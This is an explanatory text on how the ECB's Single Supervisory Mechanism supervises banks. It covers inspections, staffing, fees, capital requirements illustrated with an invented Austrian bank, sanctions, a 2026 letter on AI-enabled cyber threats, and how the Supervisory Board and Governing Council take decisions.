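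Suppose the figures show rapid growth in loans to property developers, and the team suspects that Tauern has overvalued the buildings that secure the loans. The team asks for an inspection, but it may not get one. In 2015 the ECB approved 250 of the teams' 576 requests. It considered some of the rest unjustified and lacked the staff for others.

If the ECB approves the request, the inspection proceeds as follows:

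1. The coordinator and the leader of the inspection team, called the head of mission, agree on a note that defines the scope.
2. The inspectors do most of their work at the bank, for example by comparing loan files with the values in Tauern's accounts.
3. The head of mission shows the bank a preliminary draft and invites comments.
4. The head's home authority and the ECB's inspection department check that the report is consistent with others.
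5. The head of mission completes the report, and the coordinator leads a closing meeting with the bank.
6. The coordinator turns the findings into recommendations and sends them to the bank in a follow-up letter.

In 2016 the timetable allowed up to eight weeks for the final report and another 11 for the letter. The auditors feared that findings could be out of date after those 19 weeks. In 2026 the ECB and the national supervisors are introducing shorter, more targeted missions and more concise reports.

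The team uses the year's reports, meetings and inspection findings in the supervisory review, the regular assessment of a bank's business, governance, capital and liquidity. It judges Tauern's condition and drafts the requirements that follow, including any extra capital. If the inspectors did find inflated property values, the finding is likely to cost the bank money at this stage. The team only proposes these requirements to the Supervisory Board. The ECB published the combined results for all banks on 18 November 2025.

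### Inspectors and specialists

The inspection team is organisationally separate from the standing team, although the two work closely together. The head of mission alone is responsible for the inspection report. The ECB's inspection department can ask for substantive changes, but the head may refuse, and the department then records the refusal. This independence gives some protection against a standing team that has come to like its bank or is reluctant to find out what it has missed.

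The ECB appoints the inspectors and may choose the head of mission from its own staff or from a national supervisor. In the first ten months of 2015, ECB staff led only 29 of 235 inspections (12%) and made up 8% of the inspectors. Supervisory staff from the inspected bank's home country, or from another country where it operated, led almost all the rest. The European Court of Auditors called the ECB's involvement "surprisingly low", given that the law had put it in charge of inspections. The Court wanted more ECB inspectors and more heads of mission from countries without a stake in the bank.

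National supervisors had little reason to lend inspectors for banks abroad, because they had to keep paying the salaries of staff who were away for long periods. In September 2015 the Supervisory Board agreed to refund all travel expenses, but not salaries. Five of the seven national supervisors that gave the auditors their opinion wanted salaries refunded too.

Inspections were also short of experienced leaders. In February 2015, 56% of heads of mission and leaders of model reviews had less than three years' experience of leading such work, and only three national supervisors could supply all the skills inspections needed. Even so, 54% of the banks that replied to the auditors rated the inspections good or very good, and only 10% rated them bad.

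The ECB accepted the recommendation to strengthen its presence, but replied that it would need more of its own staff to meet all the demand. Its staff has grown since, and in 2025 it finished replacing outside consultants with its own employees for part of this work. But according to its 2024 manual, national supervisors still provided most heads of mission and most team members, so the basic pattern the auditors criticised remained.

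In 2025 the ECB launched 163 inspections of significant banks. The most common subjects were credit risk (40), internal governance (31) and information technology (22). It also launched 77 investigations of internal models, the banks' own methods for calculating how much capital they need.

The ECB has specialist divisions because neither the standing team nor the inspectors can easily tell whether one bank is unusual. It calls these divisions horizontal because they work across banks. Their experts cover subjects such as credit risk, business models and stress testing, write the methods that all teams use, and advise individual teams. For example, Tauern's team may think the bank values property cautiously until a specialist shows that comparable banks assume much lower prices.

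### Too few people

When the SSM started, the ECB sorted the significant banks into five clusters by features such as size, complexity and links to other banks, with a separate group for subsidiaries of banks based outside the SSM. A bank's cluster largely determined the size of its supervisory team. In 2016 the average team had 43.6 full-time posts in the top cluster and 4.8 in the bottom one. Besides a coordinator, the ECB's minimum contribution to a team ranged from seven staff to half a post.

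A bank's risk had little influence on the number of staff supervising it, though it affected the number of tasks they had. A small bank in trouble could therefore have a long list of required checks and a team too small to carry them out. Most coordinators for the smaller banks led between two and four teams, and one led five. The model used data from 2013 and did not directly count the extra work a bank in crisis causes.

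The larger shortage was on the national side. When the SSM began, the planners worked with a mix of 25% ECB staff and 75% national staff. The ECB later described this as a widely shared benchmark and not a formal target. With 403 ECB posts, it implied 1,209 national ones. But the numbers that national supervisors reported were lower and kept falling:

| Survey | Full-time national posts in the teams |
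|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1,005 |
| June 2014 | 834 |
| September 2014 | 803.5 |
| January 2015 | 801 |

Part of the first drop came from better counting, because the 2013 figure had included inspectors and model specialists. The ECB treated the 834 posts of June 2014 as a commitment, but by January 2015 the national supervisors were 33 short. When the Supervisory Board discussed the gap that April, some members replied that they had never made any commitment and had only answered a survey about how many people they had.

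In September 2015 the chair of the Supervisory Board wrote to all 21 national authorities, warning that the SSM had on average only about 60% of the capacity per bank that American supervisors devoted to ongoing supervision. The chair asked 12 authorities for more staff. Six promised all the staff requested and the others eventually offered some, but the auditors still found that seven authorities fell short of the ECB's expectations.

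The European Court of Auditors called this "a fundamental weakness" because the system depends on the goodwill of national supervisors. It recommended that the ECB amend the Framework Regulation by the end of 2017 to make staffing commitments formal. The ECB accepted the recommendation in principle but doubted that it needed to change the law, because national supervisors already had a legal duty to assist it and to cooperate in good faith. It did not rule out an amendment if other methods failed.

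This reply is weak because the same duties were in force while the shortage arose. A duty to assist is hard to enforce if nobody has agreed how many people it requires. In 2023 the auditors checked again and found that nine of 22 national supervisors fell short on team staffing. The problem had clearly persisted, but the two counts may not be strictly comparable, so they don't prove that it had grown.

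These audits are stronger evidence about the number of supervisors than about the quality of their work, because in 2016 the ECB refused the auditors access to bank files, individual decisions and the minutes of the Supervisory Board, which it said lay outside their mandate. The shortage is well established. The ECB's internal review described resources as "very constrained especially for the smallest" teams.

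The ECB also accepted the auditors' other recommendations on the teams, with some reservations. It agreed to match staff more closely to each bank's risk, but did not want a formula so detailed that it left managers no discretion. It agreed to build a database of team members' skills if it could overcome the obstacles created by national laws on the confidentiality of personal data. It agreed to assess candidates for the teams together with the national supervisors.

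### A common way of working

Supervisors trained in some 20 countries may supervise differently. One may expect a bank to fix a weakness within a month, while another may accept a year of discussion. Mixed-nationality teams were partly meant to reduce these differences, since a Slovak and an Austrian who examine the same bank will notice where their habits differ.

The ECB also offers formal training. In 2016 it had no compulsory technical curriculum, and the auditors recommended one. It now runs an induction programme for newcomers and a foundation programme meant to give supervisors the same level of technical knowledge, the second round of which ended in June 2025. Staff can also swap jobs with a colleague at another authority in the system for one to two years.

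In February 2025 the Supervisory Board launched a supervisory culture initiative, which the ECB and the national supervisors are carrying out together over several years. Supervisors are expected to concentrate on material risks, act decisively, get problems fixed promptly and work across the system "as one team". The plan includes better communication, training and leadership.

The ECB needed such an initiative after more than ten years of mixed teams, which suggests that working side by side did not create a common culture by itself. A more charitable reading is that the initiative supports the reform of the supervisory review, which the ECB was carrying out at the same time. The ECB presents the initiative as a way to make sure that everyone applies the reforms alike. So far it has published aims and plans, and it is too early to judge the effects.

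### Who pays

Banks pay for the ECB's supervision. In 2025 it cost €689.8 million, 1.3% more than in 2024 and €14 million less than planned. The two largest items were off-site supervision, at €258 million, and policy, advisory and regulatory work, at €191.7 million. Inspections cost €104.5 million. The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory work, €5 million less than the year before. The budget ceiling for 2026 is €706.7 million.

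| | Total fees for 2025 (€ million) | Share of total | Fees as share of banks' running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant banks | 659.1 | 95.5% | 0.19% |
| Less significant banks | 30.9 | 4.5% | 0.04% |

This averages roughly €5.8 million per significant bank and €14,000 per less significant bank, but actual fees vary widely. Each bank pays a minimum fee plus a variable amount based on its total assets and total risk exposure. If two banks have equal assets but one holds mostly mortgages and the other mostly riskier business loans, the second pays more. Fines do not reduce the fees, so other banks gain nothing when the ECB penalises one of them.

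The fees don't cover the full cost of the teams. National supervisors pay their own staff, and may charge banks separately under national law. An ECB budget of €690 million therefore understates what the system costs. A national supervisor that lends more people to the teams also pays for them itself unless it can charge its banks, which may help explain why the shortage has lasted so long.

### Moving to jobs in banks

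Supervisors know a lot that would be valuable to banks, including the weaknesses of competing banks and how the ECB reaches its decisions. A supervisor who hopes for a job at a bank may also be lenient with it. The ECB's ethics rules therefore apply both before and after a supervisor leaves.

When ECB employees consider a job offer from the private sector, the compliance office checks for a conflict of interest. It can impose a cooling-off period, during which the person may not start the new job. It can also act while the person still works at the ECB, by reassigning tasks, moving the person to another post or cutting off access to information. In 2025 one resignation led to a temporary ban on taking up another job. In six other cases, the ECB took measures while the person still worked there, which it describes as "essentially internalising the cooling-off period". Such measures keep new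 information from someone who is about to leave, but they don't affect what the person already knows.

Senior officials have a separate code of conduct and ask an Ethics Committee for advice. In 2025, the committee issued 18 opinions on officials involved in banking supervision, most of them about jobs after leaving the ECB. It typically publishes its opinions after six months. The ECB also checks private financial transactions by its staff and senior officials. It found a limited number of breaches in 2025, about 55% of them in banking supervision, and judged that none was intentional.

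National members of the teams follow the rules of the national supervisors that employ them. The European Court of Auditors noted in 2016 that these supervisors had considerable discretion over the rules, within the limits of national law. The SSM already had common principles then, and the ECB issued a revised version in 2021. But the principles allow national rules to differ, so two people on Tauern's team could face different restrictions if the bank offered them both a job.

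## What supervisors can inspect, demand and impose

The SSM Regulation gives the ECB wide access to banks and the power to issue many kinds of orders to them. Its power to punish them is narrower, and for some breaches it has to rely on national supervisors.

### Access to information and premises

Articles 10 to 13 of the regulation set out what banks must show the ECB. Under Article 10, the ECB can require a bank to provide any information it needs for supervision, once or at regular intervals. The bank's holding companies, people who belong to these firms, and contractors that do outsourced work for them have the same duty. None of them can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. If Tauern, the invented Austrian bank from the previous section, rents its computing from a cloud company, the ECB can require information from the cloud company directly.

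In an investigation under Article 11, the ECB can demand documents, examine and copy books and records, and obtain explanations from the same firms and their staff. It can interview anyone else only with that person's consent. Tauern's loan officers would have to explain how they valued a building, but a borrower's accountant could refuse an interview.

Article 12 lets inspectors enter business premises. The ECB must notify the national supervisor first, but it can arrive at the bank unannounced if the inspection requires it. If someone at Tauern obstructs the inspection, the Austrian supervisor must help, if necessary by sealing rooms and records. If it lacks the power, it must ask other national authorities for help.

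Some countries also require a judge's permission for an inspection or for this kind of help. Under Article 13, the judge checks that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the ECB suspects a breach, how serious it is and how the person concerned is involved. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file, and only the EU courts can rule on whether the ECB's decision is lawful. These limits prevent a national court from stopping an inspection because it disagrees with the ECB's reasons. They also disadvantage the bank, because the EU courts may rule long after the inspectors have left.

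Article 11 also applies only to people and firms in participating countries, so it would not cover a cloud company's data centre in Virginia. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) fills part of this gap. It has set up separate oversight of critical service providers and requires banks to manage the risks of depending on them, as Buch (2026) told the European Parliament in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*.

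The ECB's annual report records 163 inspections and 77 model investigations in 2025, slightly fewer than the 165 and 78 in 2024. The subjects changed more, with inspections of internal governance rising from 24 to 31 and those of interest rate risk falling from 18 to 9. Inspectors still found that banks were slow to recognise when a borrower had become riskier, which can leave a bank with too little set aside for losses. In 2025 the ECB also began penetration tests under DORA. These tests imitate real attackers' methods to find weaknesses in a bank's systems.

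### From data to a capital requirement

The supervisory review turns all this information into requirements for one bank. For Tauern, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The team uses the year's evidence, including stress test results, to score the bank's business model, governance, capital risks and liquidity risks from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 (highest).
2. It compares Tauern with similar banks and combines the scores into an overall one, using judgement as well as formulas.
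3. It proposes a Pillar 2 requirement, guidance on extra capital, and any changes the bank must make to its management or controls.
4. Tauern comments on the draft before the ECB's decision-making bodies adopt it.

The average overall score improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025. Compared with the year before, 19% of banks scored better and 6% worse.

If Tauern ran the stress test badly, for example with unreliable data, the ECB counts this against its governance in the review and can raise its Pillar 2 requirement. The ECB also considers how much capital the bank would lose in the imagined downturn when it sets the Pillar 2 guidance, the amount it would like the bank to hold on top of all binding requirements.

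Suppose Tauern has risk-weighted assets of €60 billion and CET1 capital of €7.5 billion, a CET1 ratio of 12.5%. Every bank needs total capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, of which at least 4.5 percentage points must be CET1. The rest can be weaker forms of capital, such as certain bonds that absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. The Pillar 2 requirement covers risks that this general minimum misses or underestimates, and at least 56.25% of it must be CET1. Buffers are added on top of these two requirements and consist entirely of CET1. They include 2.5% for every bank and further amounts, 1.5% in Tauern's case, that depend on the country and the bank's importance.

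The table uses the median Pillar 2 requirement from the 2025 review, 2.3%, and the average guidance, 1.1%.

| Layer | Total capital | CET1 part | CET1 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum | 8.0% | 4.5% | 2.70 |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.78 |
| Buffers | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.40 |
| Binding total | 14.3% | 9.8% | 5.88 |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.66 |
| Total with guidance | 15.4% | 10.9% | 6.54 |

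Tauern has €0.96 billion more CET1 than it needs, provided it also has enough of the weaker forms of capital. The consequences of a loss depend on which layer it reaches. For simplicity, this example assumes that Tauern's risk-weighted assets stay the same.

- After a loss of €1.2 billion, its CET1 falls to €6.3 billion. This is below the guidance, but Tauern has broken no rule. The team will want to know how it plans to recover.
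- After a loss of €2 billion, it has €5.5 billion and is using up its buffers. EU law now automatically limits its dividends and bonuses.
- After a loss of more than €4.02 billion, it no longer meets the general minimum and its Pillar 2 requirement. Its survival is now in doubt.

If the ECB raises Tauern's Pillar 2 requirement from 2.3% to 2.8% in response to inflated property values, the bank needs €300 million more capital, including about €169 million of CET1.

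A supervisory review may change a bank's requirements only slightly. Artea bankas (2025), the Lithuanian bank that the ECB chose to keep under its supervision, announced a Pillar 2 requirement of 2.55% for 2026, 0.01 percentage points lower than before. Its Pillar 2 guidance stayed at 1.75%.

The CET1 requirement for 2026, including guidance, averaged 11.2% across all the banks in the 2025 review (ECB, 2025). Their aggregate CET1 ratio was well above that, at 16.1% in the third quarter of 2025. In November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that requirements would remain broadly stable for 2027.

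The average guidance fell from 1.3% to 1.1% in the 2025 review, although the stress test projected larger loan losses than the previous test had. Banks had become more profitable, and the profits offset the losses. Guidance can therefore fall after a run of good years even if the loans are no safer.

### Orders a supervisor can give

Article 16 of the SSM Regulation lets the ECB require a bank to hold more capital. Its remedies also cover what the bank does with its money and who runs it.

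| Area | What the ECB can do |
|---|---|
| Capital | Require extra capital, make the bank add profits to its capital, or tell it how to provide for losses |
| Business lines | Restrict activities, require the bank to sell risky ones, or make it reduce the risk in its products and systems |
| Dividends and pay | Restrict or ban payments to shareholders and holders of some capital bonds, and limit bonuses as a share of net revenue |
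| Managers | Remove members of the management body who don't meet the legal requirements |
| Liquidity | Set specific requirements, including limits on funding long-term assets with short-term money |
| Controls and information | Require better controls, a plan with deadlines for returning to compliance, more reports or more public disclosure |

The ECB can use these powers before a bank breaks a rule, if it has evidence that the bank is likely to breach its requirements within 12 months or if the supervisory review finds that the bank's management, capital or liquidity is inadequate for its risks. It may need to act early because the capital ratio is often late to show a problem. If Tauern had lent recklessly to property developers, its loans could look healthy until the developers ran out of money, and by then it would be too late to stop the lending. But when the ECB acts earlier, it relies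 more on judgement, which gives the bank more room to dispute its decision.

The ECB first addresses most weaknesses through supervisory measures, which can be non-binding recommendations or binding requirements, rather than an order of this kind. The supervisory team checks whether the bank carries them out, and the ECB can escalate if it doesn't. In 2025, almost 63% of new measures came from inspections and model investigations, and 42.5% concerned credit risk.

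Banks' risk data illustrate how slow this can be. A bank needs to be able to add up quickly how much it has lent to one industry or group of companies, and many still struggle to. The ECB published a guide on the subject in May 2024. In 2025 it reviewed the situation at all significant banks and required clear timetables, with interim milestones, for fixing the weaknesses it had found. Where earlier measures had not worked in time, it used binding ones. It can enforce these with periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the bank complies. After three years of increased attention, the ECB reported "gradual progress", but its inspectors were still finding problems with data governance and IT systems.

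### Who can impose a fine

Periodic penalty payments are meant to make a bank comply. Fines punish a past breach, and who can impose them depends on which law was broken and whether the offender is a bank or a person.

| Breach or penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|
| A significant bank breaches an EU regulation that applies directly | ECB |
| A significant bank breaches an ECB decision or regulation | ECB |
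| A less significant bank breaches an obligation it owes the ECB under an ECB decision or regulation | ECB |
| A significant bank breaches national law that implements an EU directive | National supervisor, at the ECB's request |
| A manager of a significant bank is personally responsible for a breach | National supervisor, at the ECB's request |
| A significant bank deserves a penalty other than a fine | National supervisor, at the ECB's request |

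If Tauern exceeds an EU regulation's limit on large loans, the ECB can fine it. If its bonus policy breaks the Austrian law that implements an EU directive, the ECB has to ask the Austrian supervisor to open proceedings. The ECB also has to do this to penalise the director who approved the policy, because it can't fine directors itself, though it can remove one who is unfit.

Under Article 18, the ECB itself can fine a bank up to twice the profit the bank made or the loss it avoided through a breach, or up to 10% of its annual turnover. For a subsidiary, the turnover of the whole group counts. A group with a turnover of €3 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million.

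Actual fines are much smaller. The ECB and national supervisors imposed 152 penalties in 2025 for breaches of prudential rules, according to the ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025* (2026). Of these, 131 were fines, totalling about €57.15 million, the highest in six years. The other 21 were 16 written warnings, three temporary bans on working in certain bank roles and two public statements.

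National supervisors imposed 22 of the fines at the ECB's request, including the two largest, €15 million each, both on significant banks. The statistics don't separate the ECB's own fines from the remaining national ones, but the two largest make up 52% of the total, so the ECB itself can have imposed at most about €27 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because that amount also includes a €7.67 million fine on a less significant bank and fines on individuals.

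Reliance on national proceedings can also cause delay:

| Proceedings in 2025 | All | National ones at the ECB's request |
|---|---|---|
| Active at some point in the year | 370 | 31 |
| Ended with a penalty or an ECB request | 219 | 26 |
| Suspended because of criminal cases | 216 | 123 |

The 123 suspended proceedings outnumber the active ones by about four to one. They were suspended because national courts were hearing criminal cases against the same people over the same facts. The ECB counts each breach as a separate proceeding, so a few complicated cases could account for many of the 123. Still, the ECB can do little to speed up the suspended proceedings.

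Fines may not be the ECB's most effective tool. If the ECB raises Tauern's Pillar 2 requirement by half a percentage point, the bank must find €300 million of capital, 20 times the largest fine of 2025. The comparison isn't exact, since the bank keeps the capital but would lose the fine, but the higher requirement restricts what the bank can lend and pay out while it is in force.

### The reform of 2025 and 2026

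In the first years of the SSM, the ECB concentrated on making supervisors in different countries work alike. In 2024, after a 2023 report by independent experts, it began to reform the supervisory review, and it later extended the reform to most of its other work. It now wants supervisors to spend less time on routine checks.

Teams can now spread their assessment of a bank over several years, starting with the largest risks, instead of examining every part in full each year. They took this approach to 75% of the review's elements in 2025. The ECB also finished that year's decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years. Its decisions now cover only the most serious problems, and it deals with other findings during the year.

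Approvals are becoming faster too. Banks need the ECB's permission for certain transactions that affect their capital. Since early 2026 the ECB has offered a fast track for clearly defined, low-risk ones, and it aims to decide the simplest within two weeks. It has a similar procedure for standardised deals in which a bank pays investors to take on some of the risk of its loans and so needs less capital. The ECB will check a sample of these deals afterwards. It is also simplifying the approval of changes to banks' internal models, alongside the shorter inspections it is introducing in 2026. It is reviewing its many guides for banks, withdrawing those that newer ones have replaced and making clear that guides are not binding law.

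The argument for all this is that supervisors' time is scarce. Routine bond buybacks take up hours that could go to examining a bank's property loans, and the staff shortage makes this worse. Buch also argues that unnecessary complexity can hold back growth, but that strong capital doesn't. In the ECB's April 2026 survey of lenders, banks reported that funding costs and balance sheet constraints had little effect on how strictly they lent. Banks were also paying out around 50% of their profits, which they would be unlikely to do if they were short of capital for new loans.

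Faster supervision may also be weaker. A part of the bank that the team leaves for next year can deteriorate in the meantime. A bank may take the guides less seriously if its supervisor stresses that they are not binding. The fast track for risk-transfer deals also carries a danger that the ECB itself has pointed out. If banks make many such deals and investors later refuse to renew them, the banks could suddenly need more capital, perhaps in the middle of a downturn.

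There is little sign so far that the ECB's faster supervision has come with lower capital requirements. Buch told Parliament that overall CET1 requirements were largely the same in 2026 as in 2019. But stable requirements don't show whether supervisors are examining banks as closely as before. The number of new supervisory measures fell in 2025, which could mean that banks had fewer weaknesses or that supervisors recorded fewer of them.

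The ECB's planned indicators may not settle this, and a serious test may have to wait for the next recession. The indicators include the length and relevance of decisions, the use of digital tools and whether the review finishes on time. Most of these would improve even if teams missed more risks. The ECB is developing a separate framework to evaluate whether its work changes banks, but it acknowledges that effects may be delayed, hard to see in data or caused by something else.

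### A request to every bank about AI

On 7 July 2026 the ECB sent the same request to every significant bank. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) told their chief executives that new AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed. Banks therefore have less time to repair a flaw before someone exploits it. Each bank had until 31 October to send its joint supervisory team a plan listing concrete measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and the dates.

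The plans had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better detection of intruders and the security of outside IT suppliers. Banks were to start with the systems that attackers can reach from the internet. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology, divide up their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and practise recovering from large attacks. Buch also told them to fix the IT weaknesses that earlier inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test had found.

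Each team discusses its bank's plan and monitors progress. The ECB also compares plans across banks, which should make an unusually thin one easy to spot, and will share its conclusions with the banks. Buch did not threaten penalties or invoke Article 16, but a bank that ignored the letter would still be taking a risk, because the ECB can demand information under Article 10, lower the bank's governance score or issue a binding order. DORA's requirements on IT security apply whether or not the bank answers.

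Banks need the same IT specialists for this request as for other supervision. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, asked the ECB to delay relevant inspections and penetration tests and to cancel its annual IT questionnaire, so that these specialists could work on the new threat. The ECB moved the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider changes to inspections case by case. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a questionnaire can wait a few months, but an inspection may find a flaw the bank has overlooked in its own plan.

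*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on 20 November that the 2026 supervisory review had found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of banks and given nearly three-quarters poor scores. The plans had been due less than three weeks earlier, so these results can hardly reflect any improvements the plans led to.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued a warning about frontier AI on the same day as Buch's letter. The ESRB said the leading AI providers are concentrated outside the EU, which leaves the EU dependent on them. The ECB can make a bank fix its software, but it has no authority over the developer of a model that criminals use to attack the bank, unless a supervised bank has outsourced work to that developer.

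## How a supervisory decision is made and how a bank can challenge it

A joint supervisory team can propose a requirement but cannot impose one. Suppose inspectors have found inflated property values at Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, and the team wants to raise its Pillar 2 requirement from 2.3% to 2.8%. Before the increase becomes binding, Tauern must have a chance to comment, the Supervisory Board must approve a draft, and the Governing Council must let it pass.

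### From draft to decision

The SSM Framework Regulation, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume I* (2026), governs the bank's part of the procedure. The rules for the ECB's own bodies are in *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume III* (2026).

| Stage | Normal time | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Tauern comments on the planned decision | Two weeks | Two weeks, after the decision |
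| Supervisory Board considers the draft | At least five working days | As long as the chair allows |
| Governing Council can object | Up to ten working days | Up to 48 hours |

The normal periods add up to about five weeks, not counting the time the team needs to work through the bank's reply.

The ECB has to tell Tauern the facts, objections and legal grounds it intends to rely on. Tauern replies in writing, and the ECB may also invite it to a meeting. The ECB can extend the two-week deadline for replying or cut it to three working days. For licences and purchases of large stakes, the deadline is three working days.

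Tauern can also read the ECB's file on the case, except for other firms' business secrets and any confidential material, which may include the ECB's internal documents and its correspondence with national supervisors. So the bank may see the evidence about its buildings without learning whether the Austrian members of the team disagreed with the ECB about that evidence.

The ECB may base its decision only on facts and objections on which the bank has been able to comment. If Tauern's reply leads the team to raise a new objection, the team must let Tauern comment on that too before relying on it.

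If waiting could cause significant damage to the financial system, the ECB can decide first and hear the bank afterwards. It then has to review the decision in light of the bank's comments and confirm, change or revoke it. It cannot use this procedure to impose penalties.

The Austrian supervisor is not a party to the procedure, although its staff helped write the draft. It can influence the result through the team and its seat on the Supervisory Board.

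### Why the draft has to go to the Governing Council

The Supervisory Board plans and carries out the ECB's supervision, but it cannot legally take the ECB's decisions. *Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2016) explains that the EU treaties give the ECB only two decision-making bodies, the Governing Council and the six-member Executive Board, which runs the ECB from day to day. The SSM Regulation ranks below the treaties, so it could not add a third, and the governments had chosen not to negotiate a new treaty. The Executive Board has no power over supervisory decisions, so the Governing Council takes them.

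The Governing Council's main job is monetary policy, so legislators kept its part in supervisory decisions small. The Supervisory Board's draft becomes the ECB's decision unless the Council objects in time. The Council can adopt or reject a draft but in principle cannot amend it, according to the Croatian National Bank's *How are supervisory decisions adopted under the Single Supervisory Mechanism?* (2020).

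If the Governing Council objects, it has to give written reasons, in particular any monetary policy concerns. The Supervisory Board then submits a new draft, and a Mediation Panel can help if national supervisors disagree about the objection, as the ECB's *Decision-making* describes. The Governing Council adopts general rules, such as the SSM Framework Regulation, by an ordinary decision instead.

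The non-objection procedure gives the supervisors a strong advantage. A governor who dislikes the draft on Tauern has ten working days to persuade enough colleagues to object, while its supporters need do nothing. The ECB's yearly figures count the decisions the Council adopted but not its objections, so they can't show how serious a check the Council is.

The Supervisory Board and the Governing Council are also linked through the national central banks. In 15 of the 21 countries, the voting member of the Supervisory Board comes from the national central bank, whose governor sits on the Governing Council, according to the 2025 membership list in the ECB's annual report. A governor may therefore know about a difficult case well before the draft decision arrives, and the possibility of an objection could influence what the Supervisory Board proposes, even if an objection looks unlikely under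 the formal rules.

### One country, one vote

The Supervisory Board has a chair, a vice-chair from the Executive Board, four other ECB representatives and one member for each participating country. The ECB representatives serve a single five-year term and cannot do work directly related to monetary policy. If a country's supervisor is separate from its central bank, both can attend, but they share one vote. Germany, for example, sends representatives from BaFin and the Bundesbank.

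The table groups the countries by the size of their banking sectors, following a ranking that the ECB uses to allocate committee seats.

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| Germany, France | 2 |
| Spain, Italy, Netherlands | 3 |
| Belgium, Ireland, Greece, Luxembourg, Austria, Portugal, Finland | 7 |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Slovakia | 9 |
| Chair, vice-chair and four ECB representatives | 6 |
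| Total | 27 |

A simple majority decides, which means 14 votes if everyone takes part, and the chair breaks ties. Each country has one vote, so Germany has the same vote as Malta even on a decision about Deutsche Bank. The nine countries with the smallest banking sectors and five of the six ECB members could therefore impose a decision that all 12 other countries opposed.

Larger countries have more weight when the Board votes on draft ECB regulations, which apply to many banks at once. A draft needs the support of 55% of the members, representing 65% of the population. On current population figures, Germany and France could block a draft with any third member.

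Equal votes make sense if the main danger is that a government will protect its own large banks, because votes in proportion to banking assets would give the most influence to the countries with the most to protect. The objection is that countries don't share the cost of a mistake equally. Deposit insurance is still national, so if the Board misjudges a large German bank, German deposit insurance schemes may have to pay for a decision that passed on the votes of members from other countries.

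The legal answer to this objection is that members don't represent their countries. The SSM Regulation requires all of them to "act in the interest of the Union as a whole". *Unus Pro Omnibus, Omnes Pro Uno* (Cuomo, 2022) discusses a 2016 opinion on a Finnish draft law in which the ECB read this duty strictly. The ECB held that a national supervisor's internal bodies may not instruct its member how to vote, because national interests could then drive supervision.

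Cuomo also points to an ambivalence in this arrangement. The members remain employees of their national authorities, and the Board needs them to contribute a national point of view. They are typically the heads of supervision at home, perhaps because more junior officials would find it hard to ignore a superior's instructions. But heads of supervision also have reputations at home to protect. The Board's voting rules allow the Austrian member to vote on Tauern, even if that member's own staff had missed the inflated property values for years.

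Outsiders cannot check whether a large country has ever lost an important vote on one of its banks, or whether weighted voting would have changed the outcome. The Board's proceedings are confidential, and its documents normally stay closed for 30 years. Outsiders might learn little even from a full voting record, because members who expect to lose may compromise before the vote.

### What 2,549 decisions a year look like

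In 2025 the ECB took 2,549 decisions on individual banks. Its managers took 1,395 of them, or 55%, under delegated powers. The other 1,154 went through the Supervisory Board and the non-objection procedure. According to the ECB, nearly half of all the decisions concerned the suitability of bank managers and board members.

| Subject | Share of decisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of managers and board members | 48.8% | 1,244 |
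| Banks' own capital | 11.2% | 285 |
| Internal models | 8.1% | 206 |
| Licences and large stakes | 7.7% | 196 |
| Supervisory reporting | 7.5% | 191 |
| Powers under national law | 6.8% | 173 |
| Supervisory review | 4.0% | 102 |

The decision on Tauern's capital requirement would fall in the last row. The ECB makes only about one such decision a year for each significant bank, but these decisions matter far more than most of the others. The total also includes 128 operations, such as opening a branch, that the ECB approved by letting a legal deadline pass.

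The Governing Council created the delegation framework in 2016 because the number of decisions had made it hard for the ECB to work efficiently. It relied on EU court rulings that an institution with very many decisions to take may delegate some of them, within limits. Separate legal acts define which decisions managers may take and name the managers. Any decision outside those limits goes through the non-objection procedure. The Supervisory Board can propose changing or ending a delegation at any time.

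Delegation now covers some decisions in most areas of supervision, including significance, the suitability of managers, internal models and inspections. In February 2026 the ECB added decisions on mergers, divisions and the purchase of material holdings (ECB, *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume II*, 2026). Because the Governing Council has delegated part of its power to decide, the head of an ECB department can approve a new director at Tauern on its behalf, even though the 27 members of the Supervisory Board can only propose the same decision.

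That still leaves 1,154 decisions for the Supervisory Board, or between four and five every working day. The Board met 16 times in 2025, 11 of them by video. Discussing every decision at a meeting would have meant about 72 per meeting, on top of general questions such as the stress test and the reform of the supervisory review.

The Supervisory Board took most of its decisions by written procedure. Members receive the documents and normally have at least five working days to respond. If three voting members object to the procedure, the item goes to the next meeting. A member who does not reply counts as having voted in favour. Since the Governing Council also consents by not objecting, a decision can in principle pass both bodies without most of their members explicitly approving it.

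National members probably do not study every file. Many files are routine, and members have staff who can pick out the unusual ones. The rules entitle members to regular information on all significant banks, but a member from Estonia has little reason to examine closely the suitability of a director in Portugal. Members probably look hardest at cases from their own country and at those that set a precedent.

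If so, one of the arguments for a joint board is weaker. Members from other countries are supposed to notice when a national supervisor is too lenient with a bank from its own country. If they don't read the file, the member who knows most about it is the one with the strongest national interest in the result. The main protection then comes from the ECB staff who prepared the draft and the specialists who compare banks across countries.

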